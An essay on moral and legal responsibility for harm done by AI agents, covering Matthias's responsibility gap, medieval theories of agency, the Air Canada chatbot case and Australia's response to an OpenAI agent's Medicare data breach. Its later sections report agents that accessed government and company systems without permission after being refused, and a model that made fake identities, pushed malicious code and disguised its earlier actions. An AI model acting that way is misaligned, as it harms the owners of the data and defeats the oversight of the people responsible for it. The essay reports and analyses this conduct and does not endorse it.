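For Averroes, a voluntary agent does opposite things at different times, from knowledge and deliberation. The causal test covers part of this. A system that goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right does opposite things because of where they lead. But the test doesn't show that the system knows where the cheese is or has deliberated about how to get it. Probes might help find something like knowledge. Avicenna's distinction between acting *with* knowledge and acting *from* it would still apply, because a program might contain the right information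 and act for some other reason.

Ghazali's definition is the hardest to satisfy. He requires knowledge, will and choice, including the ability to hold back. The intention quotient shows that a different program could have done something else, and List's argument shows that a less detailed description leaves several actions open. Neither shows that this program, in exactly the state it was in, could have held back. (Ghazali's account of human choice in the *Revival* does not show this about people either.)

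He might have dismissed the question before that point, because he thought nothing inorganic could have knowledge. If he counted computers as inorganic, no test of their behavior could persuade him that they know anything. He could treat a model's well-ordered sentences as evidence of someone else's knowledge, like the book written by the dead man's hand.

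## Who answers for what an AI system does

When a machine does harm, people usually blame its maker or its user. If a lift falls because its cable was too thin, the engineer who chose the cable or the owner who skipped the inspection may be at fault. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this practice fails for machines that learn. Such a machine can change the rules it follows during use, so it may do harm that nobody intended or could have predicted.

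### The responsibility gap

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if he could have foreseen it and had some control over what caused it.
2. Some learning machines do harm that neither their makers nor their users could have foreseen or controlled.
3. The machines are not responsible for anything themselves.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

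Matthias thought society would have to deal with this gap because giving up such machines was unrealistic. Most language models stop learning once a company releases them, but they raise much the same problem. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can be sure what they will do with an unfamiliar task.

Premise 1 is plausible for blame but not for compensation. The rule about a child's guardian shows that a victim may be able to recover her losses even when nobody is to blame.

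Premise 2 depends on how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day cannot predict which barn will catch fire, but he knows that one might. A developer who cannot predict what a system will do next may still know that it sometimes fails to follow its instructions. He can also be at fault for using something he cannot control, like the man who chose to get drunk. The argument therefore works only for a *kind* of harm that nobody could have expected, which excludes any kind that has already happened.

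Sometimes a developer will take every reasonable precaution and the system will still do something new and harmful. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, as nobody is to blame for a lightning strike. But unlike lightning, the system runs because the developer chose to run it, and he earns money from it. That is a good reason to make him pay for the harm, though not to say that he did wrong.

### Design decisions

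Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems are tools and that what they do results mainly from design decisions. In his view, an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, alternatives, and a moment of conscious decision, whereas AI systems get their goals from outside and behave deterministically. A chatbot may answer the same question differently because its developers built in a random element. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it, as people do with tools. Rehak thinks that calling such systems independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them.

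This warning is useful, but tracing an outcome to a decision does not show that anyone decided badly. Every road accident, for example, can be traced to the decision to build the road. Matthias could agree that the developers' decisions led to the harm and still say that the developers could not have foreseen it. Rehak would have to add either that they should have foreseen it or that they should answer for it anyway. Only a law based on the first claim would require proof of carelessness.

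Rehak also claims that these systems have no internal representation of a situation. This looks too strong, given that Gurnee and Tegmark found units that track places and dates. But he doesn't need the claim, because companies could be responsible even if it were false. An employer answers for much of what her employees do at work, even though they have intentions and make decisions.

### A share for the system

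Premise 3 has critics too, at least in law. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates moral agency, which depends on intentions and motives, from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. Legal agency does not require moral agency. Companies make contracts and get sued in their own names, whether or not they have minds.

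Fourie suggests that a sufficiently capable AI system might one day have legal agency and liability. He has in mind systems whose behaviour is persistent, hard to detect and not adequately traceable to a particular human decision. He describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities, tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The system's liability would add to the responsibility of its developers, owners or users, not replace it.

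Comparing AI systems with companies is of limited help. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company is an agent because its procedures combine what its members intend into a decision of its own. Manuel Velasquez replied that only the members act, and that people merely treat the company as if it had intentions. Even if Velasquez is right, fining a company makes sense, because it has money and the people who run it can change what it does to avoid another fine. A program has no money, and if a legislature made the program's owner fund an account for the people it harmed, the owner would be the one paying.

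Fourie does not say how anyone could hold such a system to account. The difficulty of detecting what a system does seems a better reason to make its developer monitor it than to make the system liable. If programs could be liable, a company would be tempted to argue that its program, not the company, was liable for part of the damage. Fourie does not want this result, but a legislature would have to write the law carefully to avoid it.

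### A chatbot and a statute

A company tried something like this argument in a Canadian case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of the website, was not to grant the reduction after travel. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

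According to the tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply, though the airline may not have said so explicitly, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

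The decision does not bind other courts. The case was easy because anyone who lets a chatbot answer customers can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, so there was no responsibility gap. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot was an agent, because an airline is responsible for a mistake in its leaflet and usually for the same mistake made by its clerk.

California's legislature dealt with the defence more directly in Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still use any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was partly at fault.

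The statute therefore does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist. The company can argue that the cyclist had ridden through a red light, or that no reasonable engineer would have expected the robot to swerve. The second defense is close to Matthias's argument. But the company cannot argue that because the robot swerved on its own, the robot caused the harm and the company did not. Averroes would have rejected that inference too, since he thought that the fire burned the victim and that the man who used it was still the killer.

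### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

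OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The Australian government described the agent as the one that had acted. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a later government release about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". But the government and parliament looked to OpenAI for an explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,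 declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry into AI and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised for the breach and for OpenAI's response to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to". Later he said that AI agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The first statement describes models doing something nobody told them to do, while the second describes somebody using them and having an accident, which is closer to Rehak's view. Both imply that OpenAI did not intend the breach, but Kwon did not use either to argue that the company should not answer for it.

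He said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as admitting this was a mistake. There is no responsibility gap here, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks and decided when to report it and to whom.

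The breach itself is harder to judge. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet. If the company could have done this in June, it had more control over its agents than premise 2 of Matthias's argument allows. Whether it was careless not to do so depends partly on what it knew about its agents at the time.

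### A fire, an instrument, an animal or a person under orders

After failing at one site, the agent tried another that could serve the same task. This looks more like pursuing a goal than like the way a fire spreads, burning whatever fuel it reaches, although a single episode is not a formal test of agency. If the agent was like a fire, it was not to blame, and OpenAI was to blame only if the company had been careless.

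Treating the agent as an instrument would mean that OpenAI broke into the portal, because Averroes said that people attribute an act to its first mover. That would be right if someone at OpenAI had told the agent to get the data by any means. The company would then be as much to blame as if an employee had broken in. As far as anyone has shown, however, OpenAI was using the agent to study medical spending, not to break into anything, so the principle attributes the research to OpenAI more clearly than it attributes the breach.

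An animal's owner can be responsible for harm he did not intend, like the man who carelessly opened the leopard's cage. Under the traditional English common law, the keeper of a leopard was liable for injuries it caused, however careful he had been. A dog's owner was liable only if he knew that particular dog was dangerous. If AI agents were treated like leopards, OpenAI would have to pay for any damage they caused, whether or not it could have foreseen it. If they were treated like dogs, the company's liability would depend on what it had seen its agents do before June.

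The best-known warning came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. The Medicare breach had happened in June, but OpenAI found it only while reviewing its records after the July attack became public. Unless that review turns up earlier incidents, OpenAI might say that its agents had not harmed anyone before the Medicare breach. It could not say this about a later breach, which it reported to the government of New South Wales shortly before the hearing. OpenAI could be more to blame for the later breach even if the agents behaved in much the same way both times.

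Comparing the agent to a leopard leaves out that someone had asked it for figures on medical spending. In this respect it was more like an assistant who breaks into an office to get figures his manager asked for. Nobody threatened the agent, so the case has little to do with duress. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, told Live Science that people set the goals and supply the means, while agents decide how to reach those goals. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling the gaps in its instructions.

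A human assistant would be to blame for breaking in, because he should know without being told that he may not. His employer might also have to pay. To blame the AI agent in the same way, we would need to show that it could recognise a blocked request as a prohibition and act on that. Albanese assumed that it could in the remark about "no". A model may be able to explain that breaking into computers is illegal, but this is not enough to show that it can be blamed, because a child too young to have duties can explain it too.

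Even if the agent did understand, OpenAI could retrain it or shut it down, and it is hard to see what punishing it would add. OpenAI would also be no less responsible, since two parties can both be fully to blame for one wrong, as Malik held about the killer and the man who threatened him. The animal is therefore the better comparison for deciding what OpenAI owes, even though the assistant describes what happened more accurately.

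### Failing to prevent harm

*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) reports that several Australian specialists wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. In November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. A prosecution would have been difficult because, under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent is not a legal person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had the required intention.

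On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the system to a gun, which is an instrument, but he also said that the law must keep up with how the technology "is able to act".

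The proposed offence fits both descriptions, because the company would be guilty of its own failure and not of the break-in. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the breach, or that the model had a mind. Foresight would still matter, because the steps a company can reasonably take depend on what it can expect. A company that had taken every reasonable step would be innocent even if its agent did serious damage. Australia would need something like the rule about leopards to ensure that victims in such cases were compensated.

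None of these rules works if nobody finds out about the harm. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* notes that companies could decide whether to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report them. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, with mandatory safety and security protections and a regulator that can impose penalties.
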